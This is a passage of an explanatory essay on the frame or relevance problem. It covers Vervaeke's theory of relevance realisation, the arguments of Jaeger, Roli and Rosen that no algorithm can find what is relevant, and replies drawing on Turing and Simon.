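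They think people notice themselves doing this when they solve a puzzle by insight. One example uses a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? People usually try one arrangement after another and come to suspect it is impossible, but cannot prove it. The proof is easy once they consider the colours. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the removed corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. The solver could see the colours all along but had not treated them as relevant.

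A hint does not always help. In another well-known puzzle, people must join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four connected straight lines, which is possible only by drawing beyond the square. Vervaeke and Ferraro report that in a 1981 experiment Weisberg and Alba told people to go outside the square, but this had very little effect. Like Dennett's robots, those people had relevant information and could not use it.

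### Why relevant things have nothing in common

Vervaeke does not think there can be a scientific theory of what makes things relevant. In a lecture that Lesser transcribes at length in *The Relevance Problem*, Vervaeke borrows an example from John Stuart Mill. Studying one horse teaches us a great deal about other horses, but studying one white thing teaches us nothing about other white things except that they are white. Events that happen on Tuesdays are similar. We can make true statements about them, but they have nothing important in common, they differ from week to week, and nobody could find "Tuesday-ness" in the events themselves. Vervaeke thinks relevant things are no better suited to a science. A pen, a knee and today's date can all be relevant to someone. The pen may stop being relevant a minute later, and it could not be relevant if it mattered to nobody.

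He compares relevance to biological fitness. No trait makes an organism fit everywhere, since the thick fur that keeps an animal alive in the Arctic could kill it in a desert. Darwin described a process, natural selection, that keeps producing fit organisms whatever fitness requires at the time, so he did not need a list of fit traits. Vervaeke and Ferraro conclude that there can likewise be a theory of how agents realise relevance, but not of relevance itself.

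This argument rules out a list of relevant features, but it doesn't rule out a general definition. Vervaeke's own example of a property that objects do not have in themselves is being money, which depends on people treating them as money, yet economists generalise about money all the time. Biologists can also define fitness, roughly as the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect, although they cannot tell from the definition which traits to look for. Similarly, a fact could be called relevant to a decision if learning it would change what the agent ought to do. The horse's allergy meets this definition, and the colour of the jockey's cap normally does not. But the definition would not help anyone pick out the allergy from everything else there is to know about the race, and a theory of the process would have to explain how people do that.

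### Opponent processing

Vervaeke's proposed mechanism is opponent processing, in which strategies with opposite strengths constantly pull against each other. He models it on the autonomic nervous system, one branch of which raises the body's arousal while the other lowers it. No single level of arousal suits both running from a dog and digesting lunch, so the body has no single correct level to store. The level shifts with the situation as the two branches pull against each other.

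In a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke says the standards that govern this process are logistical rather than logical. The two most important are efficiency and resilience, and neither concerns whether a belief is true or an inference valid. A listener's notes on the lecture, *Ep. 31*, record an example. A general-purpose machine is efficient because its owner can use it repeatedly. A special-purpose machine is idle most of the time but can do its own job better, so an owner who keeps both is better prepared for something unusual. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) treats efficiency against resilience as the general trade-off, which includes the choices between general and specialised methods, exploring and exploiting, and focusing and diversifying.

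The choice between exploring and exploiting is the easiest to put into numbers. Peterson and Verstynen (2019) describe it as going back to the previous plant or trying others that might return more. Suppose a bird feeds at a bush that yields 10 berries a day. Of the bushes it hasn't tried, one in four yields 20 berries a day and the rest yield 4, so the average is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. A bird with one day left before it migrates does better on average at the bush it knows. With ten days left, it would get 100 berries by staying. If it tries one new bush on the first day, it gets 200 berries when the bush is good, and 4 + 9 × 10 = 94 when the bush is poor and it goes back. The average is 120.5 berries, which is more than it would get by staying. But if the bird will starve tonight unless it eats at least 8 berries, exploring gives it a three-in-four chance of dying.

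Two opposed tendencies could bring a bird close to the right behaviour, though no bird does this sum. Suppose the pull of the bush equals the number of berries the bird found there that day, and its urge to leave starts at 4 and rises by 1 each day. The bird leaves at the end of the first day on which the urge is greater than the pull. If its feeding reduces the yield by one berry a day, the pull goes 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 while the urge goes 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and the bird leaves after the fifth day. At a bush that continues to yield 10, it stays for eight days. If hunger halves the urge, it stays at the dwindling bush for seven days. The length of its stay depends on the bush and on the bird's own condition, not on a stored schedule.

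Researchers disagree about whether the best balance can be calculated in advance. Riedl and Vervaeke argue in their preprint *Rationality and Relevance Realization* that it can't, and that an organism in unknown territory has to settle such conflicts from the bottom up as it goes along. But Peterson and Verstynen describe a simple algorithm that they say can maximise both reward and the value of information. Both claims might be true, because an algorithm for choosing among actions need not be able to discover what the actions are. In the example, the bird's only options are bushes and all that counts is berries, so the calculation leaves out a hawk circling overhead. Opponent processing explains how an animal might shift its effort among things it already treats as relevant, which is useful but only part of what the theory is meant to explain.

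Vervaeke and Ferraro also suggest that a brain might implement the process through self-organising criticality, a pattern of stability and sudden reorganisation. A sandpile shows this pattern. Falling sand builds a cone until it is too tall for its base, and then an avalanche widens the base so that it can support a taller pile. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite considerable evidence that brain activity shows the same pattern at several scales. They also claim that this is one way the brain realises relevance, but for that they rely on an unpublished manuscript they wrote with a colleague named Irving. The claim needs better support, because a sandpile also reorganises itself even though nothing is relevant to it.

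### The same water for a paramecium and a porpoise

Vervaeke calls relevance "transjective", meaning that it belongs to the relation between an agent and its surroundings. He rejects both the view that relevance is a property of things and the view that it is only in the mind of whoever finds them relevant.

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the idea with two animals that live in water. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the viscosity. The flow of water around its large moving body matters to it instead, which is why it has flippers and the shape of a fish. The water is the same for both, and how it affects each animal doesn't depend on what the animal thinks of it.

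Physicists can even measure the relation in this case. They multiply a swimmer's length by its speed and divide by the kinematic viscosity of the water, about one millionth of a square metre per second. The result, the Reynolds number, gives the importance of inertia relative to viscosity. It is about 0.2 for a paramecium 0.2 millimetres long that swims one millimetre a second, and about 3 million for a porpoise 1.5 metres long that swims two metres a second. So a relational property can be calculated exactly, and calling relevance transjective does not by itself put it beyond science or a computer program. However, the physicist already knows that the animal needs to move. She can use the number to work out which forces will matter for that purpose, but the purpose has to come from something else.

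### Goals, actions and affordances

The missing purpose is one of the main reasons the theory changed. The 2024 paper, which Vervaeke co-wrote, criticises his earlier account for treating relevance as a kind of economics, in which an agent commits limited resources to competing goals. This assumes the agent already has goals. Jaeger and colleagues accept that assumption for human beings but think it leaves too much unexplained in a bacterium. They also object that the economic account still describes a repetitive algorithm, and they believe no algorithm can fully capture relevance realisation. Not everyone who uses the theory agrees. *Realize What Matters* (2026), for example, turns it into computational principles for organising the large contexts that AI systems reason over.

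The 2024 paper keeps the economic account but tries to ground it in biology. It traces an organism's most basic goal to its need to keep producing itself, and it describes how the organism's goals, available actions and affordances change together. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a particular agent, such as an open door that lets someone through or a closed one that stops her.

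The process runs in a cycle. The organism perceives affordances, which are good or bad in relation to the goals it might pursue. It settles on one goal and on an action that seems likely to serve it, based on what it expects the action to do. These expectations need not be conscious, and in most organisms they are inherited habits. The action changes the surroundings, removing some opportunities and creating others, which can alter the importance of the organism's goals or give it new ones. The organism may also learn to do something new. The next round starts from this changed situation. When the process goes well, the organism comes to fit its surroundings more closely.

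The paper's simplest example is a bacterium that meets food and poison in the same place. A bacterium can swim towards a nutrient or away from a toxin by altering how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, change their motion. If both substances get stronger in the same direction, the cell receives conflicting signals, and how much each should count depends on the circumstances. For a starving cell, the food might be worth some poison. Once it has swum on and fed, the food matters less and the poison around it is stronger, so the same direction may now be one to avoid. The cell's own movement has changed what its surroundings offer and which of its needs is most urgent.

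Jaeger and colleagues admit that the individual bacterium does little of this. It has few possible responses, hardly any flexibility and no awareness, and it can tell good from bad only because countless generations of its ancestors went through trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues still call its behaviour "basic relevance realization". The bacterium is therefore awkwardly similar to the Brooks robots that Dreyfus criticised, except that natural selection, not a designer, determined the few features it responds to. If the robots only avoided the problem of relevance, it is hard to see how the bacterium solves it, unless the explanation lies in its whole lineage or in the fact that it has something to lose. The paper relies on both answers, but the first would not distinguish organisms from programs produced by simulated evolution, so the argument depends mostly on the second.

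### Explanation or redescription?

Natural selection is a demanding model for a theory to follow. Biologists can measure how a trait varies, how strongly offspring inherit it and how many offspring its bearers leave, and use these measurements to make testable predictions about how the trait will change. Relevance realisation does not yet have comparable measurements or predictions. The 2024 paper appeared as a "hypothesis and theory" article and reports no experiments. The facts it draws on, such as bacteria swimming up a sugar gradient, fit the theory well, but they also fit the view that a bacterium is a simple feedback device.

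The theory does have some testable consequences. Vervaeke and Ferraro say that self-organising criticality in the brain is the basic ability that makes people intelligent, so measures of the two should correlate. They also adopt the psychologist David Perkins's proposal that foolishness comes from the same self-organising processes as intelligence, when feedback loops in the brain sustain a harmful way of seeing things. If so, clever people should be just as capable as others of getting stuck in one. This is plausible, though it would also follow from most theories of bias. Kroner (2025), in *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, proposes to search the evolutionary record for innovations that changed how organisms realise relevance. One candidate is reasoning about what might have happened. The search could eventually yield more specific claims to test.

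The first step of the cycle also seems to assume the ability that the cycle is supposed to explain. Jaeger and colleagues object that heuristics cannot solve the problem of relevance, because an agent has to pick out the relevant features of a situation before it can tell which heuristic to use. But their own cycle begins when the organism perceives affordances, which are by definition the features that bear on its goals.

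They can reply that the process never starts from nothing. Every organism inherits some sensitivity to what mattered to its ancestors and only has to adjust it. That stops the regress, and it may be enough for a bacterium or a bird among bushes. The reply works less well for a fact that matters for the first time. Selection finds good variants by letting bad ones fail, but the judge of horses recognises that the allergy is important without first losing many bets. If she tries out the possibilities in her head, she needs some way to limit which ones she tries.

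### Predictive processing as a possible mechanism

Defenders of the theory have looked for a more exact mechanism in predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. On this view, the brain determines how much each error counts by weighting signals according to their precision, a measure of their reliability. The introduction to an interview with Vervaeke in Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind* summarises a paper he wrote with Brett Andersen and Mark Miller. According to this summary, trade-offs in precision weighting are central to people's ability to ignore things intelligently.

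Say the bird expects 10 berries on a bush, but from a distance it seems to see 4. At dusk, when its expectation is three times as precise as its eyesight, its estimate should be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. In full daylight, when its eyesight is four times as precise as its expectation, the estimate should be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The same surprise of 6 berries lowers the estimate by 1.5 at dusk and 4.8 in daylight, so the bird might ignore it at dusk but act on it in daylight.

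In this sense, an agent can turn the influence of a signal up or down without consulting a rule about relevance. But reliable information can be irrelevant. Dennett's imaginary robot was almost certain that no live elephants would be in the room, and the information was useless to it. *Framing the predictive mind* (2024), by the philosopher Jack Reynolds, raises the frame problem as an objection to predictive processing and discusses the claim that relevance simply is precision weighting.

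The usual answer is that an organism's predictions include the states it needs to be in. In active inference, a version of this view, an animal in effect expects to be fed, so hunger counts as an error that the animal acts to remove. Errors that affect its survival then matter more than others. Jaeger and colleagues reply that this again presupposes goals. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that a recent attempt to solve the problem of relevance this way is inadequate, and that every other framework in cognitive science has also failed to solve it.

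Active inference can still explain part of the horse example. The bettor need not have linked goldenrod to racing before, if her model of the world links pollen to breathing and breathing to speed. News of the allergy would then lower her estimate of the horse's speed, and the change would matter because she wants to win. But the same news has consequences for the stable's hay, the vet's bill and the owner's garden. She has to follow the chain that leads to the race without first working through the others, and precision weighting does not yet explain how she does it.

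## The arguments that no algorithm can do this

Nobody can yet explain how the bettor picks out the allergy, but that does not show that a computer could never do it. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, and later the biologist Johannes Jaeger and his co-authors, argued for the stronger claim that organisms do something no algorithm can. If they are right, the limit applies to neural networks as much as to Dennett's robots.

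### What it means to say that a process is not an algorithm

The claim that a process "is not computational" can mean either that computation cannot model it or that the process itself does not compute. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, illustrate the difference with the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine, and as it speeds up they swing outwards and close the steam valve. An engineer can calculate what the governor will do, so computation can model it. But few people would say that the governor itself calculates anything, any more than Dreyfus's planets do, and a governor that ran an algorithm would work much less well.

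So a brain might not be a computer, but a computer might still reproduce everything it does. To show that AI systems cannot find what is relevant, a critic needs the stronger claim that no algorithm could produce the same results. Jaeger and colleagues argue for this claim as well as the weaker one, that brains are not computers. They consider it a category mistake to treat the world as a computer, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing used "computation" to describe what a person does when following a fixed procedure with pen and paper. They may well be right, but this would show only that brains, like governors, are not computers.

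People on both sides appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, and they often overestimate what it covers. In the 1930s, Church and Turing each formally defined step-by-step calculation. The two definitions turned out to be equivalent, and so did several later ones. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a fixed procedure can calculate. Nobody can prove this, because "anything that a fixed procedure can calculate" is an informal idea, but no known general model of computation can do more. The claim that a Turing machine could calculate everything that happens in nature is a much stronger claim about physics, and the thesis does not imply it. Jaeger and colleagues reject this stronger claim.

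The claim about physics is still open. There are proofs that no algorithm can answer certain questions about physical models, but Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that all these proofs rely on something infinite, such as unlimited precision. Nobody has shown that nature contains such a case. They conjecture that organisms exploit some physical influence that no algorithm can reproduce, and that real decision-making may depend on it. The influence would have to be tiny, they add, because an organism that did not respond consistently would not survive long. The critics therefore have to identify something that organisms do and algorithms cannot.

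### The regress of search spaces

Jaeger and colleagues think that finding what is relevant is such a thing. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a large world, nobody can state in advance the set of features that might be relevant to a situation.
2. An algorithm can search only a space that someone has stated for it, explicitly or implicitly.
3. Choosing that space is a further search problem, which needs a space of its own, and so on without end.
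4. Organisms nevertheless find what is relevant.
5. Therefore, organisms do not find it by algorithm alone.

They think nobody can state the set, for several reasons. Even the small part of the world that an organism can reach may be endlessly fine-grained, and there may be endless valid ways to divide it into features. Relevant features have no general property in common, as Vervaeke had already argued. Nobody can say beforehand how the relevant features of a single situation are related, so we cannot simply infer one from another. The horse's allergy, for example, gives no clue that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner.

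These are good reasons to think that no limited being could construct a universal theory of relevance, which is the first thing Jaeger and colleagues conclude from them. But organisms don't have such a theory either. They deal with the situations they meet, and often fail. An algorithm might do equally well without one.

The immune system can respond to microbes without having a list of them in advance. It shuffles a limited stock of gene segments to make an enormous variety of receptors, and when a receptor happens to fit an invader, the cells that carry it multiply. Animals can make antibodies against synthetic chemicals that none of their ancestors encountered. Jaeger and colleagues suggest in a note that immune systems might be an elaborate form of relevance realisation without cognition. Yet a program can carry out the whole procedure, which consists of shuffling, testing and copying.

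The regress also has the weakness of Dreyfus's regress of rules. It stops if the system starts with something it did not have to choose, such as a bacterium's inherited receptors. A program can likewise start with whatever its camera records. Jaeger and colleagues object that a program with several frames and rules for choosing between them simply has one larger frame. That is true, but the bacterium's receptors and its ways of responding to them could also be described as one larger frame. If this objection rules out the program, it also rules out the bacterium, which they credit with basic relevance realisation.

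They can answer that the bacterium's descendants may evolve new receptors, which fits their theory, since they call relevance realisation "in essence, a Darwinian adaptive evolutionary dynamic". But the comparison also helps their opponents, because variation, inheritance and selection are easy to program. The computer makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats the process. Jaeger and colleagues therefore need another premise, that real evolution does something simulated evolution cannot. They hold that the possibilities open to organisms are not fixed beforehand, because organisms create new ones as they change themselves and their surroundings. If so, the argument depends on this claim about novelty, and the regress adds little to it.

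Jaeger and colleagues also concede that an algorithm can "mimic or emulate" relevance realisation, though only superficially. But if a program picked out the decisive facts about horses as often as a good judge does, a bettor would have no reason to care that it was only mimicking the judge. They say that a "semantic residue", something in the world that resists precise definition, would always escape the program. But they do not name a task on which the program would fail because of it, so their claim is hard to test.

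### Gödel's theorems as an analogy

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In the early twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped to derive all of mathematics from a complete and consistent set of axioms. Gödel proved in 1931 that this was impossible. If a consistent formal system can express basic arithmetic and a machine could check its proofs, there is a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

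Gödel's proof works by turning formulas into numbers. In a simple version of the code that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe, the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 5. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as powers of the first three prime numbers gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Since 2,430 has only one prime factorisation, anyone who knows the code can recover the formula from that number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, and Gödel constructed a statement that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proves no falsehoods, it cannot prove this statement, which is therefore true.

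Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that the large world cannot be completely formalised, given that mathematics cannot be. This is an argument by analogy. To prove their conclusion in Gödel's way, they would have to specify a formal system and identify something that organisms can do and the system cannot, but they do neither.

Gödel's theorems also limit only what a system can prove, and finding what is relevant rarely requires proof. A bettor, for example, acts on guesses, many of them wrong. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that theorems like Gödel's don't establish how intelligent a machine could be if it made no claim to infallibility. The theorems don't show that people escape the limit either. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that mathematicians do, because they can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But they can see this only if they know that the system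 is consistent, which they may not know for a complicated system.

If the analogy holds, it suggests a rather small limit. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the same comparison in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, and note that mathematicians still use number theory for most problems and that statements that do not fit the theory are "exceedingly rare in practice". By the same reasoning, an algorithm might find what is relevant in all but unusual cases. Such a limit would not stop anyone from building a program that copes as well as people do.

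The argument from search spaces shows only that nobody can write a complete theory of relevance for a machine to apply. This is a problem for robots like R2D1, whose designers tried to supply rules for relevance, but not for a machine that starts with a few fixed sensitivities and then improves by trial and error.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The argument about novelty is clearest in the 2022 paper, which discusses what people do with ordinary objects. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but one can also open a can of paint with it, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block could serve as a tractor's chassis or a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinder bores, or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues do not claim that the number of uses is infinite. They say it is indefinite, because nobody can know all the uses in advance. Put as premises,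 their argument is:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. One use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the objects, properties and rules it starts with.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover a use that was not already present, at least implicitly, in what it started with.
5. Organisms do discover such uses.
6. Therefore, organisms do something that no algorithm can do.

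Roli and colleagues sometimes conclude that algorithms cannot deal with the uses of a screwdriver because those uses cannot be listed, which doesn't follow. Nobody could list all the even numbers, but a program can recognise any of them by its last digit. Mathematicians call a set computable if an algorithm can correctly decide whether any given item belongs to it. To show that the uses of a screwdriver are not computable, one would have to show that no algorithm could judge whether a screwdriver will do a given job.

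Programs can also generate items without a list. A formal grammar combines a finite set of symbols according to rules, and it can produce infinitely many sentences. A crude grammar for an object's uses might have the pattern "use its [part] to [action] the [thing]". With 5 parts, 20 actions and 1,000 things, it yields 100,000 candidates, most of them silly. If one purpose can contain another, as when someone opens a can of paint in order to paint a door in order to sell a house, the number of candidates has no limit.

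Roli and colleagues have a good reply to this. They compare a program to a world of Lego bricks, where pieces of fixed kinds fit together in fixed ways. The number of possible structures is enormous, and unlimited if someone keeps supplying bricks. But a builder who also has sticky tape and a cutter can join bricks in ways that their studs do not allow and cut them into any shape, so nobody can say beforehand what the pieces are. The crude grammar has only a fixed set of words. If that set does not mention electricity, the grammar could produce sentences for ever without producing one about using a screwdriver to complete a circuit.

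The reply works against a program whose vocabulary consists of uses, but a program can have a much more basic vocabulary. The 2022 paper contains an example, a riddle that presents strings of digits with a number for each. The number is the count of closed loops in the digits' shapes, so an 8 scores two and a 6 scores one. Anyone who treats the digits as numbers has to invent a complicated formula instead. A program that receives only the numerical values has no access to the shapes, but one that receives a photograph of the page does, even if nobody has given it the concept of a loop.

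The same goes for the engine block. A simulation that represents only the shape, weight and hardness of solid bodies contains nothing about paperweights or cracking coconuts. But an engine block in the simulation will hold down paper and break a coconut shell. A program that tries things out there could discover both uses, although neither follows from the other.

Roli and colleagues would say that the uses were implicit in the simulation, but their argument depends on what "implicit" means. They accept that a program could deduce the coconut trick if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. If a use is implicit whenever it follows from the physical properties of things, then the uses that people and crows discover may be implicit too, since their tools also obey physics. If a use is implicit only when a designer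 has already represented it, then programs can discover uses that are not implicit. To escape this dilemma, Roli and colleagues would have to show that new uses do not follow from physical properties. They do believe that evolution brings real novelties into the world, but that is a much more contentious claim than that screwdrivers have many uses.

The premise about deduction has a similar problem. Every step a computer takes follows from its program and its data, so in that sense all algorithms are deductive. But their conclusions about the world can still be guesses. A weather program can do all its arithmetic correctly and still be wrong about tomorrow's rain.

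### A robot, a coconut and some stray electricity

Robots can also learn things from the world that no programmer told them. Roli and colleagues respond with the case of a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. They ask how the robot could know that this matters and that having just pushed the block to the left does not. If success requires several coordinated steps and the robot cannot tell whether it is making progress, it will succeed only by luck.

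Signs of progress can greatly shorten the robot's search. Suppose it needs to take three steps in the right order and has 100 possible actions at each one. If it learns nothing until the coconut opens, a random sequence of three actions has a one in a million chance of working. If each correct step produces a sign, such as a crack in the shell, the robot needs about 100 attempts per step on average, or 300 in all. The difficulty is therefore how long the search takes, and animals face it too.

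Roli and colleagues think that people and animals have insight, which is better than luck. They quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. "The insight itself is not algorithmic," they write. But Wiles was describing what discovery feels like, and his description fits a long search with occasional signs of progress quite well.

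Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe a real experiment that bears on the question more directly. Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to develop electronic controllers for robots that steer by sight. The algorithm varied the width, length and connections of individual transistors on a configurable chip. The evolved controllers relied on stray electrical effects peculiar to that chip. When the researchers moved a controller to another chip, or even to another part of the same one, it worked significantly worse. Algorithms and simplified circuits that should have been equivalent failed to produce the same behaviour.

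Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cite the experiment because these effects are hard to describe as computation. The experiment is also a problem for Roli and colleagues' argument. The search was an algorithm with a fixed vocabulary of widths, lengths and connections, yet it exploited properties of the chip that this vocabulary did not include. It could do so because its proposals ran on real hardware, where the chip's physics played the same role as the sticky tape.

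A simulated chip with idealised transistors would have had no stray effects to exploit, so Roli and colleagues may be right about closed simulations. They discuss Avida, a computer world in which digital organisms mutate, compete and sometimes evolve to feed on one another. Such simulations tend to stop becoming more complex after a while. Roli and colleagues argue that this happens because Avida's designers determined at the start what could count as food. That is plausible, though a world could also run out of novelty because it is small. Either way, their explanation would not apply to a program that keeps receiving new data from outside.

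The remaining part of the screwdriver argument is mostly about goals. Garvie and colleagues, not the algorithm, decided that a good controller was one that steered well. Roli and colleagues make the same point about deep learning, where designers choose the quantity that the program is trained to maximise. They trace the whole limitation to the claim that algorithms "cannot want anything". If that is true, a program might still find every use of a screwdriver that serves a given purpose, but it would have no purpose of its own.

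### Rosen's closed loop

Rosen began to develop his argument in the 1950s and gave it its best-known form in his 1991 book *Life Itself*. He borrowed terms from Aristotle to describe how the parts of an organism produce one another. The material cause of a marble statue is the marble, and its efficient cause is the sculptor who carves it. In a cell, enzymes are efficient causes because they drive the reactions that turn food into the cell's own materials. But enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones, and something else has to make whatever makes them, which looks like another regress.

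Rosen's answer was the metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system. Let A be the set of raw materials and B the set of products. Let H(A, B) be the set of processes that could turn one into the other. The system then has three maps, which are rules that take one thing and return another:

- Metabolism: f takes A to B, with f(a) = b.
- Repair: Φ takes B to H(A, B), with Φ(b) = f.
- Replication: β takes H(A, B) to H(B, H(A, B)), with β(f) = Φ.

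Metabolism turns raw material into a product. Repair uses the product to restore metabolism, and replication uses metabolism to restore repair. Rosen avoided needing a fourth map to restore replication by letting the product b serve as the replication map β. This is possible if, for a given product, each metabolism could have come from only one repair map, because b and the metabolism f then determine the repair map Φ. The maps now form a loop, so although the system still takes in food, each of its efficient causes has an efficient cause inside the system. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation.

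A toy example uses a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, on which 4 + 1 = 0. Each possible metabolism adds a fixed number to the raw material. The current one adds 1, so it turns 2 into 3. Each possible repair map adds a fixed number to the product and returns the metabolism that adds the total. The current repair map adds 3. From the product 3 it gets 3 + 3 = 6, which is 1 on this clock, so it returns "add 1", the metabolism already running. Only the repair map that adds 3 could have led from the product 3 to "add 1", so the product and the metabolism together also restore the repair map.

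Mathematicians call a definition impredicative if it defines something by means of a collection to which that thing already belongs. Rosen thought the loop had this character, since each map depends on the others. From it he drew a conclusion about algorithms:

1. Organisms are closed to efficient causation.
2. If algorithms could simulate every model of a system, the system would have a largest model, which includes everything that its other models capture.
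3. A system closed to efficient causation has no largest model.
4. Therefore, no algorithm fully captures an organism.

Rosen did not deny that programs can simulate much of what organisms do. He distinguished a simulation, which may only reproduce a system's behaviour, from a model, which also preserves how the system's causes depend on one another.

### The dispute over the loop

Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2006 that Rosen's proof was wrong and that some of its central notions were ill defined. Aloisius Louie, a mathematician and former student of Rosen's, replied that they had used the wrong definition of "mechanism", Rosen's term for a system whose models can all be simulated. If Louie is right, Chu and Ho did not refute the argument Rosen intended. But his reply gives an outsider no new reason to believe that every mechanism has a largest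 model and that a closed loop cannot have one.

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote Rosen's closure to efficient causation as an expression in the lambda calculus, Church's formal system for defining functions, which can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In it, a function can take other functions, or even itself, as input. For any function g, there is an expression x such that g(x) = x, so a circular definition need not be a problem. They concluded that this closure is no obstacle in principle to a computer simulation. A blogger reviewing Jaeger and colleagues mentions further attempts to represent (M,R)-systems, using process algebra and a kind of automaton called an X-machine, but still concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it goes beyond what Turing machines can compute. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with those attempts.

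Rosen's recent defenders accept the 2009 result. Roli and colleagues say that a program can model his diagram, but that any existing formal model will always leave out some behaviour of organisms. One can extend the model to include that behaviour, they add, but no extension will make it complete. Jaeger and colleagues go further and say that Rosen's claim about computability seems to miss the point, which in their view is whether anyone can completely formalise an organism.

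This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful against AI. No finite model includes everything about a thunderstorm or a lump of granite either, and nobody thinks those can find what is relevant, so a limit on complete description may have nothing to do with relevance. A program also does not need a complete description of a horse judge to pick the same horses.

Jaeger and colleagues do name one thing that the lambda calculus leaves out, which the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. Hofmeyr revised Rosen's scheme to fit the workings of a cell. His version has three processes: the chemistry that makes the cell's molecules, the transport of substances across its membrane, and the maintenance of suitable conditions inside it. Each process needs the others to be running already, so none can start first. The name contrasts with Turing's halting problem, the question of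 whether a given program will ever stop. A circular expression in the lambda calculus has no starting problem because a computer that is already running evaluates it, whereas the parts of a cell have to build one another.

The starting problem resembles Turing's less closely than its name suggests, because no one has proved that algorithms cannot solve it. Cells do not have to solve it from scratch, since each one inherits working machinery from a parent cell. Programmers face a similar circle with compilers, which translate a programming language into machine instructions. When they write a compiler in the language it translates, they use an earlier compiler to translate it the first time. A simulation of a cell can also begin with all its parts in place.

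Even so, Hofmeyr's problem points to a real difference between a simulated cell and a living one. The simulated cell makes no molecules, and the program does not build or repair the computer that runs it. A simulated adding machine still adds, but a simulated stomach only models digestion. Self-manufacture is like digestion in this respect, while finding what is relevant seems more like addition, as it did with Freeman's simulated olfactory bulb.

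Rosen's closure therefore still describes something that organisms do and ordinary computers do not. It would limit what a program can find relevant only if finding relevance required self-manufacture. Jaeger and colleagues believe it does, because they think that nothing can be relevant *to* a system without its own goals, and that such goals come from the need to stay alive.

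## The case that computation can find what is relevant

A program given the task of picking the winner of a horse race may have no stake in who wins, but it still has to find the facts that bear on the race. Defenders of computation have several accounts of how it could. The oldest begins with Turing, who replied to an argument much like Dreyfus's fifteen years before Dreyfus's first report on AI.

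### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing (1950) discussed what he called the argument from informality of behaviour, which holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could cover every situation they might face. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both show at once. The driver could decide that stopping is safest, and that decision could cause further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights alone, but he did not accept that people therefore cannot be machines.

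In Turing's reconstruction, the argument is that people would be no better than machines if they regulated their lives by a definite set of rules, but they have no such rules, so they are not machines. This is a fallacy. The same reasoning would show that Rex is not a dog, since he would be a dog if he were a poodle and he is not a poodle.

Turing suspected that people accept the argument because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and his example is that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Replacing the rules with laws makes the argument valid, because Turing accepted that every machine obeys such laws and that whatever they regulate is some kind of machine. But the critic then has to show that there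 are no complete laws of human behaviour, and Turing thought that no amount of searching could entitle anyone to conclude that there are none.

Turing supported this with a small program on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Someone could watch the program for a thousand years and might never discover the exact laws it followed.

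Turing's distinction explains how skilled judgement could be computable even if it can't be codified. The exact rules of a neural network specify only how to multiply and add numbers, not what to do at a traffic light. However, the distinction only removes an objection. Turing's Manchester program gave unpredictable but pointless replies, and a program needs some method of finding what matters to deal sensibly with a broken traffic light.

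### Searching less

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people and animals rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing. Someone selling a house cannot compare every possible buyer, but she can accept the first offer above a minimum price, and lower the minimum if no such offer arrives.

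Satisficing makes the number of options much less important. If one offer in five is good enough and the offers come in random order, the seller considers about five on average, whether there are fifty possible buyers or fifty million. Satisficing helps much less when almost nothing is good enough, as with a combination lock that only one number opens.

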